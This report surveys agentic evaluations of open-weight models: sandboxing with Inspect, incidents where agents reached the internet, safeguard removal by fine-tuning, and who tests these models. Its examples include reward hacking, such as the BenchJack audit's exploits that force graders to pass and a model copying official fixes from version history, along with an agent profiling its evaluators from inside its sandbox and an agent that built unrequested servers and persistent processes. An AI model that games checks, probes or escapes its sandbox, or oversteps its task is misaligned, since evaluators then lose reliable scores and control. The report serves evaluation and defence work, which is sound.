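# Who runs agentic evaluations of open-weight models, and under what safeguards

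## What an agentic evaluation is and what open weights change

In an agentic evaluation, testers give an AI model tools and a task, then score what it does. The model runs commands, edits files or browses websites over many steps, whereas in an ordinary benchmark it only answers questions. A model that works this way is called an agent. Companies, government institutes, academics and hobbyists run these tests to learn, for example, whether a model can repair software or break into a computer network.

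An agent takes actions, so testing one can do damage. Who can insist on precautions depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or by arrangement with the developer. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

### One run, step by step

Suppose three researchers want to know how well a newly released open-weight model fixes bugs. They download the weights, which are large files that do nothing on their own. They then rent a machine with suitable processors and start an inference server, the program that runs the model and answers requests. At this point the model can only receive text and return text.

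The harness is the software that passes the task to the model, carries out the tool calls in the model's text output and records the run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes it as the runtime environment around the model. In the review's example of an agent that adds a feature to a large codebase, the harness sequences the steps, validates outputs and manages failures. In the researchers' run, the harness sends the bug report to the inference server. The model might reply with a request to list the files in a directory, and the harness then has the command executed and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits a fix or hits a limit.

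If the harness ran those commands directly on its own machine, the agent would have the same access as the researchers, including to their passwords and the rented machine's access keys. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the danger in a simpler case, where a grader runs a student's homework. The submitted program can send the grader's login keys to an outside address, rewrite the test file so that every test passes, use up computing power that other jobs need, or leave a process running after grading ends. The slides extend this list to agents that build or test unfamiliar code, and a model doesn't need to be especially capable to do any of these things.

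The harness therefore sends the commands into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. This is usually a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. *Isolation Levels*, part of the evaluation organisation METR's documentation for its test platform, explains that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. If researchers save money by putting the inference server, the harness and the container on one rented machine, an agent that exploits a kernel flaw could reach the weights, the keys and the grading files.

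A careless configuration can give a container control of the host even when the software has no flaw. The UT Austin slides show a command for Docker, the most common container software, that gives a container the host's entire file system and the socket that controls Docker. A guide from the University of Cambridge describes a sandbox built on a small virtual machine, where the agent can reach the project's own files, a Docker service inside the virtual machine, and whatever outside network the policy allows, but not host processes or the rest of the host's files.

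Fixing the bug will probably require software packages from the internet, so the researchers must also decide how to handle egress, the network traffic from the sandbox to outside systems. They can block it, allow all of it, or restrict it to an allowlist of approved addresses. They can easily get this wrong without noticing. Suppose they use Inspect, the free evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's Inspect documentation, Inspect generates a Docker configuration with networking switched off if the user supplies none. But a user's own configuration file replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker gives containers outbound internet access by default. A researcher who writes such a file only to cap the memory therefore connects the agent to the internet unless the file also includes a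 line that disables networking.

In this arrangement the agent needs no connection to the inference server, because the harness calls the model. Some agent programs, though, run inside the sandbox and must call the model from there. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with one of these, the open-source agent OpenClaw. The institute at first closed all outside connections except internal relays to the models, and prompted the agent to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified AISI from network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings. One call to the model interface returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a chronology of the institute's research. When AISI replaced the real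 keys and addresses with dummies, the agent found other ways to get the same information. Because the agent was told to look, the experiment measures what an agent can discover in a sandbox, not what a bug-fixing agent would look for. The leaked information was in the environment, so either an open-weight or a closed model could have read it.

In the last step, scoring, the harness runs a set of tests on the repaired code. If the test files were in the container during the run, the agent could have read or edited them, and a high score might reflect reward hacking, which is success by a route that the task's designer did not intend. Adding the tests only after the agent has stopped, in a fresh container, removes most of that opportunity. The repaired code could still be unsafe to open after scoring. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) recounts Pillar Security's findings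 about several commercial coding tools. In the code editor Cursor, the agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a command into a configuration file, and the editor then executed that command outside the sandbox. A researcher who opens the agent's work in an editor on a laptop may be running the same risk.

### How Inspect classifies isolation

AISI released a set of sandboxing plugins for Inspect in August 2025, along with a protocol for choosing among them. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the protocol, which classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's contact with external systems, including the internet.

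The axes are worth keeping separate because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. A virtual machine with unrestricted internet access protects the evaluator's own computers fairly well but does little to protect anyone else's. A container with no network access may be adequate for the bug-fixing test but a poor choice for a model that is good at kernel exploits. Evaluators have the least room to restrict tooling, since taking away the agent's command line would change what the test measures.

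The toolkit's three plugins differ mainly in scale and in host isolation. The plugin for Docker Compose, which describes a group of containers in a single file, is the easy starting point. The plugin for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, suits more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. For high-risk evaluations, AISI offers a plugin for Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. The current AISI documentation also lists options from other suppliers and one named "local", which provides no sandbox and runs commands in the evaluation's own file system. AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who extend Inspect, reserves "local" for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. For teams without their own cluster, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* separates the agent from the harness at little cost by connecting Inspect to rented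 cloud sandboxes while the Inspect process stays on the tester's machine.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI gives security as the first reason for this design, since Inspect initiates everything that happens inside the sandbox. The design also keeps the run's logs, the answer key and the inference server's credentials outside the sandbox, and lets evaluators change the sandbox without rebuilding the rest. The design has two limits. The output of each command returns to Inspect, and AISI is considering a future in which an agent uses that channel to attack Inspect's code. The sandbox also restricts only the work that tools send to it. AISI describes tool code as running in the evaluation process and requesting work from the sandbox, so a custom tool that fetches web pages can reach the internet even when the test's container has no network access.

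Several established evaluators use this design. AISI helped its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research to adopt the sandboxing plugins. METR has since built its own platform on Inspect, as AISI reported when it published an engineering playbook in 2026. The three researchers can download the same software, but they lack the procedure around it. Under AISI's protocol, a senior responsible owner and a technical lead should decide the level of isolation case by case. In a team of three, both roles may fall to the person who wants the result.

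### What "escape" can mean

News reports have used "escape" for almost any test in which an agent reached systems it was not supposed to reach. Strictly, an agent escapes only when it defeats a boundary that was in force. OpenAI (2026) reported an escape in this sense, in which models without direct internet access exploited an unknown flaw in the relay that supplied them with software packages. In two other cases there was no working boundary to defeat. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet by "an open path", a connection that the evaluators believed was closed. AISI's *Incident Report*, about agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test, rejects the word "escape" because the institute had intentionally permitted internet access. The models in all three cases were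 closed.

The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the agent defeated a boundary, the evaluator needs a stronger one. If a path was left open, the evaluator needs to check before the run what the sandbox can actually reach, since strengthening other boundaries would not have helped. Neither measure addresses an agent's misuse of access it was supposed to have, because, as METR's documentation puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." In that case, the evaluator needs narrower permissions, a clear statement of scope, and a person or automated system monitoring the run.

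Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. OpenAI's package relay was both a permitted route and a boundary, and Miner argues that the sandbox itself held while a trusted service failed. This report still counts the case as an escape because the relay was there to limit what the models could reach, and they broke that limit. Every address on an allowlist is both a route and a boundary in this way, including the package registries that coding tests can hardly do without. Classifying a case also requires a record of the configuration, which outsiders rarely have. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the configuration was disputed after the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached GitHub, a public site for sharing code, during a company's security test. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*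 (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, uses "escapes" in its title but describes a configuration flaw in its text.

### What publishing the weights removes

In each of those closed-model tests, a developer had some control over the conditions. AISI could switch off the developers' misuse filters because it was a trusted testing partner. Evaluators want reduced safeguards to measure a model's full capability, and with a closed model they have to ask the developer for them. Once Anthropic suspected a problem, it could search the records of 141,006 runs and stop all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. Nobody else is in a position to grant the three researchers reduced safeguards, or to search their records and stop their evaluations.

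In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Developers of closed models surround them with filters that detect and block harmful requests. A developer can publish such filters alongside open weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. Refusals trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can do it, and people have already shared thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose. Casper and colleagues expect that users can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that developers can at best make this onerous.

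Releasing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor its use. Requests to a closed model pass through an interface where the developer can verify customers, look for misuse and enforce its rules. When users download the weights, their requests never leave their own machines. The developer can still attach an acceptable-use policy, and Casper and colleagues count enforcement of such policies among the available measures. But a clause requiring testers to use a virtual machine, for instance, would be hard to enforce when the developer does not know that a test is taking place. The developer also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI withdrew an update of its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model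 with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

Many people want open weights because of this same freedom. Researchers outside the large companies can study a model closely without permission, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier. For the three researchers, open weights also mean that no one can alter the model between runs, but they alone now choose the safeguards.

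In many tests of open-weight models, the tester never downloads the model and instead uses a copy hosted by another company. One reason is size. AISI's playbook describes the computing needed to host the largest open-weight models as "supercomputer-scale". The blogger theartificialq (2026) tested the open-weight Kimi K2.6 as a hacking agent one day after its release, in three runs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting models. A hosting company can keep logs, filter requests and close an account, much as the developer of a closed model can. However, the host may have no connection with the developer, and the tester still builds the sandbox. The host would see the agent's commands but could not easily tell whether their target was a practice machine or somebody's server.

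Using a hosted model can also let it get around the tester's network restrictions, because some providers offer web search or code execution on their own computers, where those restrictions do not apply. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Researchers who serve the weights themselves avoid this problem unless they install such tools on their inference server.

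A host's controls work only while testers have reason to use that host. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and was due to publish the weights by July 27, according to CAISI (2026). Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have cut off a reckless tester. Afterwards, a tester turned away by one host could use another or download the model. Casper and colleagues note that ending a hosted service makes a model much less accessible but does not stop anyone from using existing copies.

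## Who tests open-weight agents: what the published record shows

Developers, government institutes, non-profit organisations, universities, companies and private individuals have all published tests of open-weight models. The biggest difference between them is when they can test. Before the weights are public, a tester needs either the developer's cooperation or a hosted version of the model, and a bad result can still delay the release. After the release, anyone can test the model, but a bad result can only serve as a warning. The evidence below all concerns open-weight models, and closed models appear mostly for comparison.

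### Tests before the weights are public

The fullest published example from a developer is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, then measured the result. OpenAI called this malicious fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, it used reinforcement learning to reward the model for being helpful whatever the request, which removed the model's refusals without reducing its ability. In another set, OpenAI tried to maximise the model's ability in particular fields by training it on data collected from each field, training it to use tools such as a browser and a command line, and keeping the best of several attempts at test time. The cybersecurity work included an agentic coding environment.

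OpenAI compared the results with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used the open-weight comparison to show marginal risk, which is how much a release would add to what attackers already have. In aggregate, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored below o3.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its method and gave them an early draft with preliminary results. METR (2025) examined whether the experiments could show that gpt-oss-120b might reach the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework for biological and chemical risks and for cybersecurity. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or take a position on whether OpenAI should publish the weights. This inventory therefore lists METR as a reviewer of OpenAI's testing rather than as a tester of the model.

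*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how three outside organisations tested its Inkling models. The non-profit FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. The testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow, and those who assessed safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. Thinking Machines also did its own adversarial fine-tuning.

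Both companies judged their models partly against what people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker gains little from a second model that is no better than the first. It is a weaker test over a series of releases, because each new model raises the limit for the next, so every release could pass while the total danger grew. Meta used the same comparison for its Code World Model. It left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption seems too generous, since an attacker needs no such expertise if somebody else has already shared a version without refusals.

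Government institutes can also test a model before its weights are released if the developer offers a hosted version first. Moonshot AI's release plan for Kimi K3 left up to eleven days between the hosted model and the weights. During that gap, on July 23, 2026, the two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two agentic tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks in which an agent tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at it, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It performed well below the strongest closed models but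 above GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field.

Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the models under different conditions. The American closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

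The assessment acknowledges that the practice network is unrealistic because nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent, and its builders deliberately included a route for attackers. It doesn't describe the agent's sandbox or the sandbox's outside connections. AISI has published the sandboxing software it uses and its reasons for building it. In August 2025 its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was also running more tests that ask an agent to break out of a sandbox. But outsiders can't tell from the software how the institutes configured it for Kimi K3.

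Not every open-weight model is assessed this way. The US government has disclosed little about its voluntary programme for reviewing models' safety. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. If he is right, the institutes chose to assess Kimi K3, and the next developer has no particular reason to expect an assessment.

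### How many developers test for what open weights allow

OpenAI and Thinking Machines are exceptions. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write that developers mostly inherited their evaluation practices from closed models, and that these practices fail to account for the risks of open weights. They propose four approaches that would account for those risks, which they call "proportional evaluation" and label PE1 to PE4. They then check these against 37 families of open-weight models (groups of related models, often one design in several sizes) released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

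"Most" means at least 19 families, so more than half the field did nothing that met the review's standard. The figure is not a count of agentic evaluations, since a developer may have run many ordinary benchmarks, some of them with tools, and still have met none of the four. It also doesn't show whether the tests that did take place were safely isolated.

In a separate review of developers' safety reporting, Casper and colleagues looked for evaluations of models that had been tampered with, for example by fine-tuning away their refusals. They found such evaluations for only one model, gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' work on Inkling would make a second. RAND's summary doesn't name the one family that satisfied its criteria, and it may not be gpt-oss, because those criteria may ask for more than tampering tests.

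Other documents support the same conclusion, but not all of them are independent evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes testing under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon, citing the RAND review and work by Casper, who is also an author of that review. FAR.AI reached a similar view earlier and independently. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), it wrote that public disclosures did not suggest that open-weight developers were comprehensively evaluating their models with the safeguards removed. It published the toolkit so that others could run such evaluations.

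All of these reviews depend on what developers disclose, so outsiders cannot tell a developer that tests privately from one that does not test. Some may have run tampering tests without publishing the results, but a company that wanted credit for caution would have reason to publish them, and secret tests would not help the people who later download the model. Developers also lack an agreed method. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering, so a conscientious developer would have to decide for itself how much fine-tuning is enough.

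### Tests after release

Government institutes can test a model on their own schedule once its weights are public. CAISI (2026) evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Its British counterpart estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

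CAISI also published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Part of it covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its task. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, both against hijacking and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. CAISI notes that users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so the finding applies only to the model as Z.ai released it.

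The non-profit SaferAI has compared the same model, GLM-5.2, with the closed Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. AISI and CAISI can compare closed models with their safeguards off. SaferAI evidently lacked that access here, so it could fully measure only the open-weight model.

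Some companies test models as a service to buyers. Artificial Analysis, a commercial benchmarking firm, ranks open-weight and closed models on an index that combines nine evaluations. One is Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line. The firm publishes the name and version of each evaluation, so others can look up the tasks.

Ubicloud, an infrastructure company, compared open-weight models from the Kimi, Nemotron and DeepSeek lines with a Claude model. It reported that all except the DeepSeek model refused 96–99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. The test used text requests without tools, and its results are a poor guide to how agents behave. When AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to develop attacks, its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The Kimi versions may differ, and the requests do differ, but a buyer who saw only the refusal rates would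 probably expect a Kimi agent to be more cautious than the institutes found.

Security firms have a more direct interest in what agents can attack. Frontier Security ran the test in which Kimi K3 reached GitHub. Another firm, Calif, publicly challenged people to re-exploit a known flaw in Apple's macOS, and at least one outsider tried it with an open-weight model.

Published scores also depend on scoring choices that readers may not notice. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on CTI-REALM, a security benchmark that scores several stages of a task separately. On the first stage, the median open-weight model scored 0.63 and the median closed model 0.43 under the benchmark's own metric. Under the paper's replacement metric, the open-weight median stayed at 0.63 and the closed median rose to 0.70. Changing the metric also reversed the lead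 on the third stage. The best open-weight model and the best closed model were within 0.04 of each other on every metric, which the paper does not treat as enough to rank them. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that open-weight agents are ahead or behind unless the tester also publishes the scoring rule.

### The joint exercise of the government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has run a test to study such problems of method. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which involved participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The participants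 mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, and treated the models' results as secondary.

For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. They used 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks, which they translated from English into eight other languages, including French and Telugu. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Still others tested whether the agent would cause harm through carelessness. For example, it might have to post a batch of tweets from a file, one of which contained a password.

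The exercise had an unusually simple safeguard, which was to use only synthetic tools that imitated actions without performing them. If an agent tried to send the user's money to a stranger, it would get a plausible reply, but no money would move. The participants chose this approach partly to avoid unexpected real-world effects, and they accepted some loss of realism. Synthetic tools also make correct sandbox configuration much less important. The method suits tests of what an agent is willing to do, but it would be harder to use for hacking tests, where the agent needs real software to attack.

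The participants first had difficulty finding suitable tasks. Few public benchmarks test the safety of agents, so the participants adapted questions meant for chatbots, for example by changing "write instructions to do x" to "do x", and added matching tools. Some existing benchmarks used a language model to simulate the tools. That is flexible, but the same call can produce different answers on different runs, which would have made the comparison between languages unreliable, so the participants wrote fixed tools by hand. They then had to decide how much of the tools' code to translate, and tried to follow the coding habits of programmers in each language.

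Scoring the runs was harder. Human annotators and two other models, again one closed and one open-weight, judged each run, and the participants counted how often the people and the models disagreed about whether the agent had passed. People could mark a run as impossible to assess, but the model judges could not, and the participants left those runs out of the disagreement rate. Because these runs were often hard even for people, the published rate may make the model judges look somewhat better than they are.

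An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing outright, but refusing an innocent task counted as a failure. In tasks where the danger was carelessness, an agent could also fail because it was technically unable to use the tools. A weak agent might therefore get a low safety score without doing anything dangerous, and a reader would have to check the separate reasons for failure to tell. The comparison between the open-weight and closed agents is also hard to interpret. The open-weight model was smaller, and its developer offered specific support for only three of the languages tested, English, French and Hindi. If it did worse in Kiswahili, for example, its size or training data could explain the result as well as its open weights could.

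In the cybersecurity part, the participants also analysed the effects of prompt variations and virtual machine bugs. Either can change a score even when the agent's ability has not changed, and a tester working alone has no one else's runs for comparison.

### What academics do with open weights

University researchers account for much of the published work on open-weight models, but less is known about how many of them test agents. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how researchers use the weights in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They picked eight model families, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to Meta's Llama-3, and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned each one, all from 2019 to 2024. They found 258 cases in which the research required access to the weights, or 242 if a paper that used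 several families counts once.

Researchers in these papers fine-tuned models for particular tasks, trained them further on new data, examined their internal workings, compressed them, combined them with other models, modified them and measured how well they ran on different hardware. In a smaller sample of 137 papers on closed models, researchers almost exclusively used prompting, which CSET defines as giving a model an input and observing its output. Nearly 90% of the open-model papers had authors at academic institutions, about half had authors at companies, and roughly a third were written jointly. American organisations contributed to 64% and Chinese organisations to 38%.

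These figures are good evidence of why academics value open weights, but weak evidence about agentic evaluation. Most agentic evaluations count as prompting under CSET's definition, because the harness only exchanges text with the model. A paper that only tested an open-weight agent on a set of tasks would not have needed the weights, so it would not have been among the 258. CSET's sample also ends in 2024 and favours papers that had had time to gather citations. The study does show that many university groups know how to fine-tune a model, which is the skill they would need to test an agent with its refusals removed.

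University groups can still run smaller open-weight models on their own equipment, but many will have to use somebody else's for the strongest ones. Most of the models in CSET's sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times the top of that range.

### People who test alone

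Individuals can do demanding work with the same models. In *Calif MIE, Part I* (2026), the security researcher Matt Suiche describes having an agent running on Kimi K3 attempt Calif's macOS challenge over five days, a much longer effort than theartificialq's three runs with Kimi K2.6. The agent was active for 43 hours and used an estimated 8.8 million tokens. It completed several intermediate steps but had not gained full control of the target system by the time of the post.

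Suiche left the technical choices to the agent and acted more like a reviewer, telling it when an approach was a dead end or when it needed to think harder. The agent built servers and analysis tools, most of which nobody had asked for. When the post appeared on August 4, 2026, an automated process the agent had set up was still repeatedly restarting the target, waiting for favourable conditions.

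The target was a virtual machine running on a physical Mac, a sensible precaution because the work involved crashing the operating system many times. But that virtual machine contains the agent only if the agent's own commands also run inside it, and the post's section on the set-up mentions neither a sandbox for the agent nor any limit on outbound network traffic. Suiche may well have had both, as there is no particular reason to list them in a write-up for other security researchers.

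Another reason to read the account with caution is that the agent wrote it. The post appears as a guest contribution by "Twinkle", Suiche's name for his agent, so the description of how closely a person supervised the agent comes from the agent itself. According to the post, Kimi K3 was chosen because it does not refuse security work, and the same project would have failed early on with a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Some solo testers may therefore choose open-weight models because no developer will interrupt their work, which also means that nobody outside would notice if a test went wrong.

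The two bloggers' posts don't show how many other people run such tests, and neither do surveys of published evaluations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gathered 183 sources that evaluated models after release, and 152 of them came entirely from third parties. That suggests that outsiders do most of the evaluation once a model is available. But the study covers subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, not agents, and its search for third-party papers kept mainly peer-reviewed work. Suiche's post would probably have been excluded even if the study had covered agents.

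Download figures don't show how many hobbyists run agentic tests either. Those for gpt-oss-120b include downloads by people who wanted a chatbot, companies building products and automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly, but they leave out testers who use a hosted copy. Miller and colleagues note that people use open models all over the internet and that no central organisation collects data on what they do. The number of hobbyist testers is therefore unknown, as is the share who use a sandbox. Those who publish may not be typical, because they have at least kept a record of their runs.

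## How test runs are isolated: evidence from benchmark code and papers

Nobody knows what share of testers use a sandbox, but most of the benchmarks they run are public. The download usually includes container files, network settings and grading scripts along with the tasks, so the code gives a fair idea of the isolation testers get by default. The papers describe what some testers added.

Isolating a test run protects the score by keeping the agent away from the answers and the grading scripts. It also protects people and systems outside the test by limiting what the agent can reach beyond its sandbox. A benchmark can provide one protection without the other. An agent that fixes a bug in a container without a network connection can hardly harm anyone outside, but if the tests run in the same container, it can rewrite them and pass. Running the tests on a separate machine makes the score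 much safer, but an agent with full internet access can still harm people and systems outside the test.

Many of the experiments below used closed models, but the flaws they exposed are in benchmark code that testers of open-weight models also use.

### The BenchJack audit

In May 2026, a team at UC Berkeley published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. Their program, BenchJack, takes a coding agent through the audit in three stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code to learn how grading works and where the tested model's output reaches the grader. It then looks for eight classes of flaw, which the team derived from earlier cases of reward hacking and also turned into a checklist for benchmark designers. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any task.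 The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without altering its code beforehand, and use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of mixed tasks, the exploit passed 300 of 903. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all.

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark gives the agent a real bug report and then runs the project's tests on the agent's patch. The tests use pytest, a Python testing tool that automatically loads any file named conftest.py. SWE-bench restores the official test files before grading, but it keeps other files that the patch adds. BenchJack's patch adds a nine-line conftest.py that changes every result to a pass, and it passed all 500 tasks without fixing any bugs.

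Wang and colleagues name the one or two major flaws that made each benchmark's exploit possible. The counts by class are as follows.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4: SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2: MLE-bench, WebArena |
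| Code execution in the evaluator | The grader executes text that the agent wrote | 2: NetArena, AgentBench |
| Injection into a model judge | The agent's answer contains instructions to the judging model | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1: WebArena |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader gives credit without checking the work | 1: MLE-bench |
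| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent could have forged | 4: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | 0 |

Injection, weak matching and gaps in scoring logic are scoring flaws that a better sandbox would not fix. The other five classes involve a missing or misplaced boundary, though most of them mainly put the score at risk. Excessive permissions threaten outsiders most directly.

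The zero in the last row is misleading because it means only that no exploit depended mainly on excessive permissions. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list seven benchmarks whose containers lack basic restrictions, such as a closed network or an ordinary user account instead of root (the administrator account): MLE-bench, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified, NetArena, OSWorld, AgentBench and Terminal-Bench. The list may be incomplete, since it omits SkillsBench, where the agent also runs as root according to the same paper.

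AgentBench originally did not protect its scores or anyone outside the test. In its database tasks, the grader executed part of the agent's answer as Python code. The code ran in a container that had root privileges and access to the socket that controls Docker on the host. A single answer could therefore change the scores and, with one more command, take over the tester's machine, though BenchJack's exploit changed only the scores.

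A second agent then patched AgentBench. In the operating-system tasks, the tested agent's sandbox now had no network connection and no special privileges. This protects outsiders well, but most of the checking scripts still ran inside the sandbox, where the tested agent could replace the shell and the Python interpreter with programs that always report success. BenchJack's next exploit passed 135 of the 903 tasks, all operating-system tasks.

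In MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning skills on old competitions from the website Kaggle, open network access made cheating possible and also put outsiders at risk. The benchmark splits each public dataset with a fixed random seed, so an agent could download the original data, repeat the split and recover the hidden answers. This worked in 74 of 75 competitions. The patched version used a fresh seed and kept the answers out of the container, but it left the network open so that agents could call hosted models. An agent could still download the original data and match its rows to the test questions, which also worked in 74 of 75 competitions. Researchers who serve an open-weight model on their own machine can run the agent with the network closed.

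A scoring flaw can also let an agent run code outside a well-isolated sandbox. OSWorld tests agents on a desktop inside a virtual machine, but in one task the grader reads a setting from that machine and executes it as Python on the host. Any code the agent puts in the setting therefore runs outside the virtual machine.

The BenchJack paper is unclear about how its agent, which was instructed to write exploits, was isolated. The main text describes the results as coming from runs in a Docker sandbox, but the appendix describes an isolated machine with the Docker sandbox disabled.

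These exploits show what a model could do, but not how often models do it. Many of them used scripted replies instead of a model. But Wang and colleagues cite a real case, the open-weight model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the project's version history and copying the official fixes. Blocking network access would not have prevented this, because the history was in the container.

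Patching helped only where the original design was sound. A first round of patches cut BenchJack's success rate by more than half on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, the rate was below 10% on all four, and BenchJack could no longer find an exploit for WebArena or OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after the first round. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices that a small patch can't fix, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment.

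### Grading in an environment that the agent has changed

Running the tests in a fresh container after the agent has stopped is only a partial remedy. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main evaluation frameworks and found that most still take their measurements in a place that the agent's work controls.

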